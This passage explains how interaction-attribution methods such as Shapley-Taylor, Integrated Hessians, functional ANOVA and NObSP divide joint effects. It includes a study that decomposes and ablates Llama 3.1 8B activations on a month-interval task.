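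Completeness also leaves open how an interaction index divides higher-order terms. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that the Shapley-Taylor index stays complete if the feature orderings in its average have unequal weights. Other indices give different shares. For a model that adds c whenever three features are all present, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair c/3, for a total of c, while the older Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 3c/2. *Faith-Shap* (2022) proposes another index that is unique under its own axioms, and *SHAP-IQ* (2023) notes that the values of some indices change with the maximum interaction order.

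Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that Integrated Hessians, which extends integrated gradients to pairs of features, assigns part of a joint term to the individual features. For x₁x₂ with a baseline of 0 and both features equal to 1, it gives each feature ¼ and the pair only ½, although neither feature changes the output alone. They propose a corrected version that assigns the full 1 to the pair.

Dhamdhere and colleagues applied their index to a film-review classifier. In the sentence "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction between the negation and "disappointed" accounted for 0.778 of the total change in the score. In a question-answering model, they found interactions between words in the question and matching words in the passage, such as "percentage" and "percent".

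For these text models, an exact calculation over every word would have taken too long, so integrated gradients was first used to select influential words. An allocation rule therefore affects which interactions are calculated. Integrated gradients scores both features in example A at 0, so such a filter could discard them and miss their joint term of −2.

### Averages instead of a baseline

Functional ANOVA, a decomposition from statistics, measures each effect against an average over possible inputs instead of a fixed baseline. Suppose that in example A the group is equally likely to contribute 2 or 0, and the complement −3 or 0, independently of each other. The average output is 0.5. Knowing that the group contributes 2 raises the average by 0.5, and knowing that the complement contributes −3 lowers it by 0.5. The joint term makes up the rest:

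| Comparison | Starting value | Group | Complement | Joint term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Average over inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Neither row divides the joint term, but its size differs between them. A user who reports the joint term separately still has to choose a baseline or an input distribution.

*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) keeps the list short by combining all interactions into one residual. It describes a prediction as one curve per feature, plus the residual and the final layer's bias. For each feature, it runs the network on a sample of inputs with only that feature active, and again with only the others active. An oblique projection then isolates the feature's own contribution by removing whatever the other features could also account for.

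For 20 features, the method produces 20 curves and one residual instead of a million terms. On a synthetic problem with known curves, it scored 0.989 for reproducing them, compared with 0.966 for KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by sampling, and 0.922 for integrated gradients. But the residual doesn't show which features interact, and the result depends on the sample and on the baseline for inactive features.

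Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, keep every interaction separate by varying only three words. They give Llama 3.1 8B an interval between two months, such as January to March, and ask which month comes the same interval after a third. Using all combinations of months, they split the model's last-token activations at every layer exactly into an average, three single-word terms, three pair terms and one three-way term.

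In the middle layers, the term for the first two months reflected the interval between them. From about layer 18, the three-way term reflected the answer. The other two pair terms were also strongly organised by the difference between their months, so all three pairs might have seemed to matter.

Arora and colleagues then removed one term at a time and let the model continue. Removing the first pair's term around layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced accuracy, as did removing the three-way term in later layers. Removing either of the other pair terms made almost no difference. The decomposition had found real joint effects in the activations, but only removing them showed which ones the model used for its answer.
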